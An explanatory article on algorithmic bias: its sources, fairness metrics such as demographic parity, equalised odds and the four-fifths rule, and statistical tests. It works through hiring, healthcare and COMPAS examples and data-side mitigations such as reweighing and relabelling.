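# Reducing bias in machine learning, and testing for it under deployment-like conditions

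## What bias in machine learning is and where it enters

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples. Developers supply many past cases instead of writing out rules, and an algorithm finds patterns that connect the facts of each case with its outcome. Employers, banks, hospitals and courts use the resulting systems to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, extra medical care or bail. In most of the literature on fairness, such a system is biased if it systematically disadvantages a group of people. The group usually shares a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex or age for which the law restricts unequal treatment or people consider it wrong.

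Papers on bias in machine learning began to appear regularly in 2008, mostly from European data-mining researchers, according to the introduction to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023). Part of the concern is that a system can process thousands of résumés almost at once, while a prejudiced recruiter judges a few dozen a day, as *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) points out. But the people who would otherwise make the decisions are often biased too. Barocas and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which automated loan underwriting was more accurate than human underwriting and produced smaller racial disparities.

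### The parts of a system

Suppose a company wants software to sort job applications. The software uses a model, a mathematical function that takes facts about an applicant (the inputs, or features), such as grades and years of experience, and returns a number, the score. Developers fit this function to training data, a table of past cases in which each row holds one person's inputs and a label, the recorded outcome that the model should predict. The label might be the person's average performance rating after two years in the job. The model then scores each new applicant, and the company interviews only those above a decision threshold.

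Developers keep some cases out of training so they can check the model on new ones. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives an example in which a developer with 1,000 records might use 600 for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model and 300 for the final test.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, predicts the next word or fragment of a word from the text before it. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing, then usually train it further to follow instructions. Because the same model can summarise a CV, rank ten candidates or draft a rejection letter, there is no single label to check its output against and often no explicit threshold, which makes its bias harder to measure.

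### Bias as error and bias as disadvantage

In an older, statistical sense of the word, an estimate is biased if its average over repeated samples differs from the true value. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a retailer whose delivery estimates are always a few hours too early, an error unrelated to customers' group membership. They contrast this with Amazon's free same-day delivery. A 2016 investigation found that in many US cities, Black residents were less than half as likely as White residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Amazon answered that it had designed the system around cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor. Even if that is true and the cost estimates had no statistical bias, Black residents were still disadvantaged.

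A gap between groups does not prove unfairness, though. Few people would have minded if Amazon had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit. The racial gap matters because of the history of segregation behind it. We cannot determine from statistics alone whether a gap is unjustified or harmful.

Bias can cause harms of allocation, when a system withholds a job, a loan or a treatment from members of a group, and harms of representation, when it stereotypes or demeans them. For example, translation software reproduced stereotypes when it translated Turkish's gender-neutral pronoun as "he" or "she" depending on which gender is stereotypically associated with the occupation in the sentence. Researchers have paid more attention to harms of allocation because their effects are immediate and easier to formalise.

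Discrimination law also distinguishes disparate treatment, which means handling people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which means that a rule produces worse outcomes for one group even if it looks neutral. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, explains that deleting the protected attribute from the data does not prevent disparate treatment, because other permitted inputs, such as a postcode or a college, indirectly reveal something about it. These inputs are called proxies. Equal outcomes don't rule out disparate treatment either. A model might favour women on one input and penalise them on another, so that the totals even out while individual women and men still face different standards.

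### Samples and labels in a hiring system

Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of harm in the life of a system, from the state of the world before anyone collects data to the way people use the output. Bias can enter the hiring software at nearly every step.

When a company trains a hiring model on the people it has hired, the data include few members of groups it seldom recruited and nothing on how rejected applicants would have performed. A model generally does worse on people who differ from the majority and are rare in its training data. Geographic gaps in the data can have the same effect. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did significantly worse at recognising, for instance, bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan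 or India.

Collecting more data can help when a sample has too few examples of a group, but not when the labels are biased. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical colleagues at a hospital. One finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and improves it by adding records of women who had heart attacks. The other builds a model to rate job candidates from their résumés and finds that it rarely rates women as suitable. He adds data on many more women, but the model doesn't improve because its labels are human ratings that undervalue women, and the labels in the added data have the same bias.

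Label bias is error in the recorded outcomes that differs between groups, which makes the reference answers themselves unfair. It is hard to detect. If one group has lower performance ratings, managers may be prejudiced, a hostile workplace may be holding the group's members back, or the difference may go back to schooling. The ratings alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### A badly chosen target

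The company could predict sales closed instead of ratings, but customers' prejudices may affect which salespeople they buy from. Developers can rarely record what they care about directly, so they choose a measurable substitute, and a poor choice distorts every later step.

The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to find patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, such tools covered roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration. The algorithm did not use race. Its label was a patient's total medical spending in the following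 year, on the reasoning that sick people cost more.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). This gap arose because the label was cost. Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with equally many illnesses, because of barriers to getting care and, probably, the way the health system dealt with them. A score that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

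This algorithm would have passed an ordinary accuracy check. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, close to the equal costs that a fair predictor of cost should show. The gap appeared only when researchers compared the scores with health records, which the algorithm's label left out. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with total cost as the label and 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions. Doctors could overrule the scores but corrected little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those actually enrolled, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. This was one algorithm at one academic hospital, but cost was the industry's usual label at the time.

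### Inputs, averages and users

A flawed label also changes which inputs a model should have. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain this with arrests, which courts' risk tools use as a stand-in for crime. Take two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed district. If the district has little influence on offending, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since fewer are needed there to produce the same record. But a model trained to predict arrests will give that person the higher risk score, because another arrest is more likely. Adding the district makes the model better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime. In general, an input does harm when, given the other inputs, its correlations with the stand-in and with the true outcome have opposite signs.

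Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then revisited the health-care case, using a synthetic version of the data released by the original team. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more patients with serious needs at every programme size, and more of the patients it selected were Black.

Removing inputs is less attractive when they are relevant to the job. The age at which someone started programming correlates with gender in many societies, but it is also some evidence of experience. In real datasets most inputs are proxies to some extent, so removing them all would leave a developer with little to predict from.

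Training can make bias worse. The usual objective is to minimise the average error over all the training cases, which gives a small group little weight. If a model misjudges 3% of a majority that makes up 95% of applicants and 43% of the remaining 5%, its overall error is still only 5%. A single rule for everyone can also be wrong for a particular group. An unusual name may hint at a fake account where most people share a few common names, but not in a culture where names vary widely.

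Bias can also enter when people use the output. A recruiter may defer to the score, or trust it only when it confirms a first impression. Managers may use a tool for a decision it was not built for, as courts did when they began using criminal risk scores in setting the length of sentences. Records of the people the company hires then become the next round of training data.

### Before, during and after training

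Mitigation is any change to data, training, outputs or use that aims to reduce a measured bias. Researchers group the technical methods by when developers apply them. Before training, developers can alter the data, for example by giving more weight to under-represented applicants. During training, they can add a fairness term to the objective. After training, they can adjust the model's scores or thresholds without changing the model itself, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group.

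According to *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI* (Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2024), each point of intervention has a typical weakness. Changing the data may discard useful information, changing the objective trades some performance for fairness, and changing the outputs may leave the cause of the bias in place. The choice should also depend on where the bias comes from. For example, reweighting the hospital co-worker's résumés would not correct his ratings.

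### The claim that tests should resemble use

Alvarez and colleagues say that tests of whether a system is biased, or whether a mitigation has worked, should match the conditions in which people will actually use the model as nearly as they can. They hold audits of systems already in use to the same standard. Official guidance contains similar demands.

The advice grew out of NoBIAS, an EU-funded network that trained 15 doctoral researchers in computer science, law and social science and ran from January 2020 to June 2024. The project divided its work into understanding bias, mitigating it and accounting for it, and the claim belongs to the last part. It opens a short passage on reproducibility, which also names poor documentation as a key obstacle to evaluating systems and repeating results. Alvarez and colleagues offer no experiment to support the claim, so it is best read as the judgement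 of experienced researchers, which could be wrong. The project's coordinator, Wolfgang Nejdl, raised a related worry in *Fairness awareness training helps researchers reduce AI bias*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research-results service. He said that researchers sometimes take the data that are easiest to get, whether or not these represent the situation they want to model.

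A benchmark is a fixed, shared dataset or set of prompts used to score many systems in the same way. The alternative is a deployment-like test, in which the inputs, people, settings and decisions resemble those of the intended use. A modest claim for deployment-like testing is that a good benchmark result needs to be confirmed by such a test before anyone relies on it. A stronger claim is that benchmark results provide little information about bias in use. Evidence for the modest claim may fall well short of supporting the stronger one.

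The most direct support would come from systems that looked fair on benchmarks but treated groups unequally in use, where a more realistic test would have caught the problem. The evidence would be stronger if mitigation methods also ranked differently on benchmarks and in use, since benchmarks are largely used to choose between methods. One example of a problem found after deployment concerns accuracy rather than bias. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before it had been independently evaluated. A later independent evaluation of 38,455 hospitalisations found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, as *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts.

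If benchmark scores predicted bias in use reasonably well, that would be strong evidence against the claim, because benchmarks take few resources to run and anyone can repeat them. Facial analysis offers evidence for both sides. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common benchmarks, which therefore failed to reveal how badly commercial systems performed on them. But it was another benchmark, with a better balance of images, that exposed the failure in 2018.

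More realistic tests may also include fewer people. A test at one employer may include only 40 applicants from a small group. If their true selection rate is 50%, chance alone can move the observed rate by 15 percentage points. Ferrara warns that standard audits of small groups often flag violations that are only noise. Realism also doesn't help if the outcome measure is wrong. A hospital could have tested the cost algorithm on its own patients, with its own doctors and cut-offs, and still found almost nothing wrong if it compared the scores with spending.

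## How bias is measured

A fairness test compares rates between groups, and whether a system passes can depend on which rates the test compares. Suppose a company's model screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and we know that 500 applicants in A and 300 in B are qualified. In both groups, the model selects 80% of the qualified applicants (its true positive rate, or TPR) and 20% of the unqualified ones (its false positive rate, or FPR). It therefore selects 400 + 100 = 500 people from A and 240 + 140 = 380 from B.

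| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | qualified ÷ applicants | 500/1,000 = 0.50 | 300/1,000 = 0.30 |
| Selection rate (s) | selected ÷ applicants | 500/1,000 = 0.50 | 380/1,000 = 0.38 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | qualified and selected ÷ qualified | 400/500 = 0.80 | 240/300 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | unqualified and selected ÷ unqualified | 100/500 = 0.20 | 140/700 = 0.20 |
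| Positive predictive value (PPV) | qualified and selected ÷ selected | 400/500 = 0.80 | 240/380 = 0.63 |

The three most common criteria each require some of these rates to match. With P(x | y) standing for the probability of x among people who are y, they are:

- Demographic parity, or statistical parity: P(selected | A) = P(selected | B).
- Equalised odds: P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B), and the same for unqualified applicants.
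- Predictive parity: P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B).

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly and fails the other two criteria. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), along with a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only the true positive rates to match.

### The four-fifths rule

Selection rates are rarely identical, so auditors need a way to decide how large a gap is too large. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, which here gives 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. Under the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The model narrowly fails this test, since selecting 20 more people from B would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8.

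The four-fifths rule has exceptions in both directions. Under the guidelines published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to computer science's habit of treating the ratio as the legal test. Courts commonly use significance tests instead, and choose among them based on the facts of the case. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC has announced plans to rescind the guidelines, but the announcement does not change the law.

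Papers calculate the ratio slightly differently. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) divides by the rate of a group the auditor designates as privileged, so the result can exceed 1. Other papers set a limit of 0.2 on the difference between selection rates and attribute it to the four-fifths rule, but this is a different test. The difference in the example is 0.12, so a model that fails the four-fifths rule would pass this test.

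### Why the measures conflict

A group's selection rate depends on its base rate as well as on the model's errors:

s = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

For A this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50, and for B it gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap between their selection rates is (pA − pB) × (TPR − FPR), which here is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, use this relation to show that demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold if and only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the model is equally likely to select qualified and unqualified applicants.

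Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar equation for predictive parity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are equal base rates and a model that makes no false positives at all, in which case everyone it selects is qualified. (A model that selects only unqualified people also meets the condition, uselessly.)

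Changing the selections in the example shows the trade-offs of meeting each criterion. Where a cell in the table below has two numbers, the first is for A and the second is for B.

| Selections | People selected | TPR | FPR | Impact ratio | Qualified among selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model as it is | 500 / 380 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.76 | 80% / 63% |
| 500 from each group, including every qualified person in B | 500 / 500 | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 1.00 | 80% / 60% |
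| Only 60 unqualified people from B | 500 / 300 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.09 | 0.60 | 80% / 80% |
| As in the row above, but keeping a random 300 of A's 500 | 300 / 300 | 0.48 / 0.80 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 1.00 | 80% / 80% |
| A lottery for 440 places in each group | 440 / 440 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 1.00 | 50% / 30% |

If the model becomes more accurate for B and wrongly selects only 60 people from B, it achieves predictive parity, but the impact ratio falls from 0.76 to 0.60. A model can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity, but then a qualified applicant has a 48% chance of selection in A and an 80% chance in B.

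Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Here a "positive" is a high-risk label, which can hurt the person who gets it. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were correct. In the data, which covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended within two years. Because these base rates differed, a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates of some kind. Moving the high-risk cut-off from 4 to 7 on the ten-point scale, as some of ProPublica's critics preferred, still left a large imbalance.

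Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores before a threshold is applied. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, meaning that 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 should actually be positive, and likewise for every other score. The second is that people who are actually positive should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who are actually negative should too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

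To see why in the example, let y be the average score of qualified applicants and x that of unqualified ones, and suppose both are the same in groups A and B. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. This gives 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5 for A and 0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3 for B. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Avoiding false positives was enough for predictive parity, but it is not enough here because calibration also applies to the low scores of people the company rejects.

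Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges. It does not establish which condition to give up.

### Which measure suits which decision

The main practical argument for demographic parity is that it needs no labels. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it when the recorded outcomes are untrustworthy, and Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions. Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, describe a test that the Dutch human rights institute applies when an organisation uses profiling to decide whom to investigate. The institute checks whether each group's share of those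 picked matches its share of the population, which Bargh and colleagues prove is equivalent to demographic parity.

Hardt and colleagues object that a company could satisfy demographic parity by selecting qualified people from A and unqualified people from B, which may happen without ill will if the company has little data on B. They also object that when base rates differ, the criterion rules out even a perfect predictor. B has only 300 qualified applicants, so if the company selects 500 people from B, at least 200 must be unqualified. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) add in *Fairness Through Awareness* that an employer could deliberately choose unqualified members of a group so that their failure appears to justify discrimination later.

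Equalised odds avoids these problems. A perfect predictor always satisfies it, and a company that predicts badly for one group has a reason to collect better information about that group. But it depends on the labels, which may themselves be biased, and some of them are missing. A company can check predictive parity using only its employees' performance ratings, but to calculate true or false positive rates it would also need ratings for the applicants it rejected, which it does not have.

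*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) raises a different objection, that false positive rates depend on who is in the group. Suppose 300 more people from B apply, all plainly unqualified, and the model rejects them all. B's false positive rate falls from 140/700 = 0.20 to 140/1,000 = 0.14, although nothing has changed for the original applicants. Worse predictions can also lower a group's false positive rate. If a court equalized rates this way, the defendants it detained would not be the riskiest ones, because chance would affect whom it detained.

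The argument for calibration and predictive parity is that a score should mean the same thing to the person using it, whichever group it describes. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of success for men and a 50% chance for women, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat men and women with the same score differently. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), predictive parity in hiring means that the men and women hired are equally likely to be skilled.

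Even when high-risk labels are equally reliable for every group, defendants who would not have reoffended can receive harsher penalties in one group than in another. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives the maximum penalty to people labelled high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is then the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the penalties were one year and five years, a 20-percentage-point gap in false positive rates would mean 0.8 extra years on average for the group with the higher rate. If a high-risk label instead brings help, such as a rehabilitation programme, the concern shifts to people who would reoffend but are labelled low-risk.

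The choice between comparing error rates and comparing selection rates depends on how far one trusts the labels and on whom the errors harm. Error rates seem better when a mistake harms the person being assessed and the outcome is fairly objective, such as whether a borrower repaid. For the hiring model, where the label is likely to be a manager's rating, a conclusion based on equalised odds alone would be hard to defend. Selection rates are observable, but a gap in them is a reason to examine the base rates and the labels, and doesn't by itself establish whether the model is biased.

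### Individuals, matched pairs and causes

Group averages can hide how individuals are treated. Dwork and colleagues proposed that similar people should have similar chances of each outcome. This requires a measure of how similar two people are for the task, and Hardt and colleagues note that a suitable one can be hard to find. For auditors who have such a measure, *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) offers a significance test, with a tolerance adapted from the four-fifths rule.

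A matched-pair test gives a system two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as two copies of a CV with different names. It doesn't need labels or base rates. It detects a reaction to the name, but it misses bias that works through a proxy such as a postcode, because the proxy is the same in both copies. The model in the example could treat both inputs in every such pair identically and still have an impact ratio of 0.76.

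Causal measures test whether the protected attribute affected the decision, and through what causal path. Group rates cannot show this. Hardt and colleagues showed that two situations with different causes, which most people would judge differently, can produce the same statistics on groups, outcomes and decisions. Telling them apart requires assumptions about the inputs, such as whether gender influences which college people attend.

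Ferrara describes a method of testing for bias in rankings whose scoring rule is secret. It removes the parts of the ranking and the protected attribute that the observed, job-relevant features explain, then checks whether what remains of the two is related. A relationship suggests bias, though it could also come from a relevant feature that nobody recorded.

### Gaps that chance could produce

All these rates come from a limited number of people, so some gap will appear even if a system treats groups alike. The two-proportion z-test compares the observed gap in selection rates with the gap that chance would typically produce:

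z = (sA − sB) / √[s(1 − s)(1/nA + 1/nB)]

Here nA and nB are the numbers of applicants, and s is the selection rate of both groups combined, 880/2,000 = 0.44. The denominator, the standard error, is √(0.44 × 0.56 × 0.002) ≈ 0.022, so z is 0.12 / 0.022, or about 5.4. By convention, a gap is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time when there is no true difference. A z at least as far from zero as 5.4 would occur by chance less than once in ten million tests. The test assumes that everyone applied for the same job, since pooling several jobs can create or hide a gap.

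With 100 applicants per group and the same selection rates, the impact ratio would still be 0.76, but z would be only 1.7. If a company instead selected 50% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 45% of 10,000 from another, the ratio would be 0.9, above the four-fifths limit, but z would be about 7. A fixed limit on the ratio does not account for sample size. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early study of such errors, found that the rule would miss a large number of real cases of discrimination and would often flag fair procedures. Significance alone can also mislead, because even a trivial gap is significant in a large enough sample. It therefore makes sense to report both the size of a gap and its uncertainty.

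### Small and intersecting groups

Parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subsets, as Dwork and colleagues pointed out. A company with 100 applicants from each of four groups might select 30 Black women, 50 Black men, 50 White women and 30 White men. The selection rate would be 40% for women, men, Black applicants and White applicants, so separate checks by sex and by race would find no disparity. Auditors therefore need to check combinations of attributes, but each added attribute divides the sample into smaller groups.

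Ferrara's thesis addresses this with a test that adapts to group size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) first presented the test, which compares a group's selection rate with that of everyone else. It starts with four counts, the numbers of people selected and not selected inside the group and outside it. If every count is at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which divides the gap between the two rates by its estimated standard error, much like the z-test above but without combining the groups' rates. On the shared example, the Wald test also gives about 5.4.

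The Wald test is unreliable for small groups because it estimates each group's contribution to the uncertainty as s(1 − s)/n, where s is the share of the group selected and n is the group's size. If a model selects neither of the two people in a group, s is 0 and so is the contribution, as though two people were enough to establish the rate exactly. The method therefore switches to Bayesian inference when any count is below 30. It starts by treating every division of the population among the four sets as equally plausible, then updates this assumption with the observed counts. It draws many possible divisions from the updated distribution and calculates the gap for each. The test reports a violation only if the range covering the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero.

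Ferrara and colleagues compared the two approaches on Adult, a census-based dataset, using a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The intervals below show the gap, in percentage points, between a group's rate of favourable predictions and everyone else's.

| Group | People | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
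| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

For the two girls, the Wald interval is far too narrow. Bootstrapping, a common alternative that resamples the data, gave the same interval. The methods nearly agree in the larger groups. The total number of violations on the Adult dataset barely changed once the switching point was 10 or higher.

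The researchers also trained models on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small group, a fixed limit of 10 percentage points indicated unfairness in roughly half the splits, while the size-adaptive test gave the same result every time. On the Adult dataset, the fixed limit missed a gap in a large group that the size-adaptive test detected.

Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. If a system rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections before the test can detect a disadvantage. If the system rejects 90%, which is common when many people apply for few jobs, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. At that rate, finding no violation in a group of 20 is not evidence of fairness, so auditors have to plan for group size before they collect data. Comparing true positive rates is even harder, because only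 the qualified members of each group count.

In very small groups, the method's result still depends on the starting assumption. The published procedure also tests each group separately. The race, age and sex categories in the Adult dataset form 40 combinations, so at the 5% level about two would appear to show a violation even if every true gap were zero. Ferrara and colleagues are also concerned that auditors could try several measures and publish the most flattering one, so they ask auditors to report every measure tested.

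## Reducing bias through the training data and the training objective

The simplest way to stop a model from using sex or race is to delete that column from the training data. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, tested this on four public datasets. On each, they trained a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their inputs, with and without the protected attribute, and measured the gap between two groups' selection rates. On the Adult dataset of US census data, the gap between men and women was 16.5 percentage points with the sex column and 16.7 without it. The gap fell slightly on German credit data (from 11.1 to 9.3) and on data about crime in US communities (from 40.1 to 38.1). On Dutch census data, it fell by about half (from 34.9 to 17.9).

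Deleting the protected attribute from the training data may not remove bias, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. The US census data, for instance, also record whether someone is a husband or a wife, which reveals their sex. Developers can also delete the inputs most closely correlated with the protected attribute, but accuracy tends to fall as they delete more. On the census data, almost every correction that Kamiran and Calders tried gave a better combination of accuracy and equality than deletion.

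To find out whether proxies remain, a developer can try to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned this into a test for the four-fifths rule. It uses the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups, which is 50% for a coin toss. Let β be the selection rate of the less selected group. If even the best predictor has a balanced error rate above

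1/2 − β/8

then no model that uses these inputs and selects that share of the group can fail the four-fifths rule. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants from each of groups A and B, β was 0.38, so the limit is 45.25%. Someone who guessed "A" for every selected applicant and "B" for every rejected one would be wrong about 50% of A and 38% of B, a balanced error rate of 44%. That is below the limit, as it should be, since the model's impact ratio was 0.76. The test depends on the quality of the predictor, because a weak one may miss a proxy that a stronger model would exploit.

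Ferrara describes a related check on the trained model. The check calculates how much each input contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from these contributions. If the second model predicts the attribute more accurately than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even if it selects them at equal rates.

Because many proxies are also relevant to the job, the methods below mostly keep them and use the protected attribute during training to counteract the bias.

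### Reweighing and resampling

Reweighing gives each training case a weight, so that in the weighted data the label no longer depends on the group. For a case in group g with label y, the weight is

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

The numerator is the share of cases that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has them. Suppose the 2,000 applicants in the example are training data. Half are from A and 40% are qualified, so if group and label were unrelated, qualified people from A would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the data. They make up 25%, so each gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8.

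| | Qualified, A | Unqualified, A | Qualified, B | Unqualified, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 300 | 700 |
| Weight | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.86 |
| Weighted total | 400 | 600 | 400 | 600 |

During training, an error on a qualified person from group B counts 1.33 times, and an error on a qualified person from group A counts 0.8 times. In the weighted data, 40% of each group is qualified, so knowing someone's group no longer helps predict the label.

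Reweighing doesn't guarantee that the trained model will select the groups at equal rates, because the weights don't apply to the people it is later used to assess. Suppose the new model still selects 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in both groups. In the weighted data its selection rate is 44% for both A and B, but among real applicants it again selects 500 people from A and 380 from B. Kamiran and Calders say only that a model trained on corrected data is likely to discriminate less. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found that reweighing often left "substantial disparity". They also point out that their own method can produce the same weights when it aims for equalised odds, although reweighing's inventors designed it for demographic parity.

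Reweighing also does not correct biased labels. Someone in B who is wrongly labeled "unqualified" keeps that label, and their record is given a weight of 0.86. The method's main attraction is that it is easy to apply. Amsterdam used reweighting in a model that selected welfare applications for investigation.

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the data until the four sets have the sizes in the table's last row. They leave out some qualified people from A and unqualified people from B, and duplicate some people from the other two sets. Uniform sampling chooses these people at random. Preferential sampling chooses borderline cases, on the theory that prejudice is most likely to have decided those. A developer finds them by training a model on the original data and ranking everyone by their estimated chance of a positive label.

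How well this works depends on the algorithm that learns from the resampled data. On the US census data, preferential sampling reduced the gap from 17.9 percentage points to 0.1 for a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the labels of the most similar past cases. For a decision tree it reduced the gap from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

### Relabelling

Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, changes the labels themselves. It needs the same ranking as preferential sampling. The number of labels to change in each group is

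M = gap × nA × nB / n

where the gap is the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels. In the example this is 0.2 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 100. The method takes the 100 people in B who rank highest among those labelled unqualified and marks them as qualified. It also takes the 100 people in A who rank lowest among those labelled qualified and marks them as unqualified. Each group then has 400 qualified people.

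If the original labels were accurate, this adds 200 errors to the data. If they were biased, it may remove errors, but only if it picks the right people. It picks them using a ranking from a model trained on the same biased labels.

By the same arithmetic, demographic parity would lower a perfect predictor's accuracy in the example from 100% to 90%. Kamiran and Calders proved that a perfect predictor loses accuracy linearly as the gap between the groups shrinks. With two groups of equal size, it loses at least half a point of accuracy for each percentage point taken off the gap. Real models that produce scores can often lose less at first, because they can change their least certain decisions, some of which were wrong anyway. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels. Feldman and colleagues note that a fall in accuracy may even be desirable if the old accuracy came from reproducing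 discriminatory decisions.

### Repairing the inputs

Feldman and colleagues change the inputs and keep the labels as they are. Their method finds each person's rank within their group, takes the value at that rank in every group, and replaces the person's value with the median of those values. In their example, which uses invented test scores, women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750, each two standard deviations above their group's average, both now have 625. The order within each group stays the same, so a company can still pick the strongest applicants from each.

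After a full repair the input has the same distribution in both groups, so on its own it reveals nothing about group membership. A developer who wants to keep more of the original information can move each value only part of the way:

new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

with λ between 0 and 1. How much a full repair costs varies greatly with the data. Feldman and colleagues measured usefulness as 100% minus the balanced error rate in predicting the label. It fell from about 74% to 72% on the US census data, but from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance, on the German credit data.

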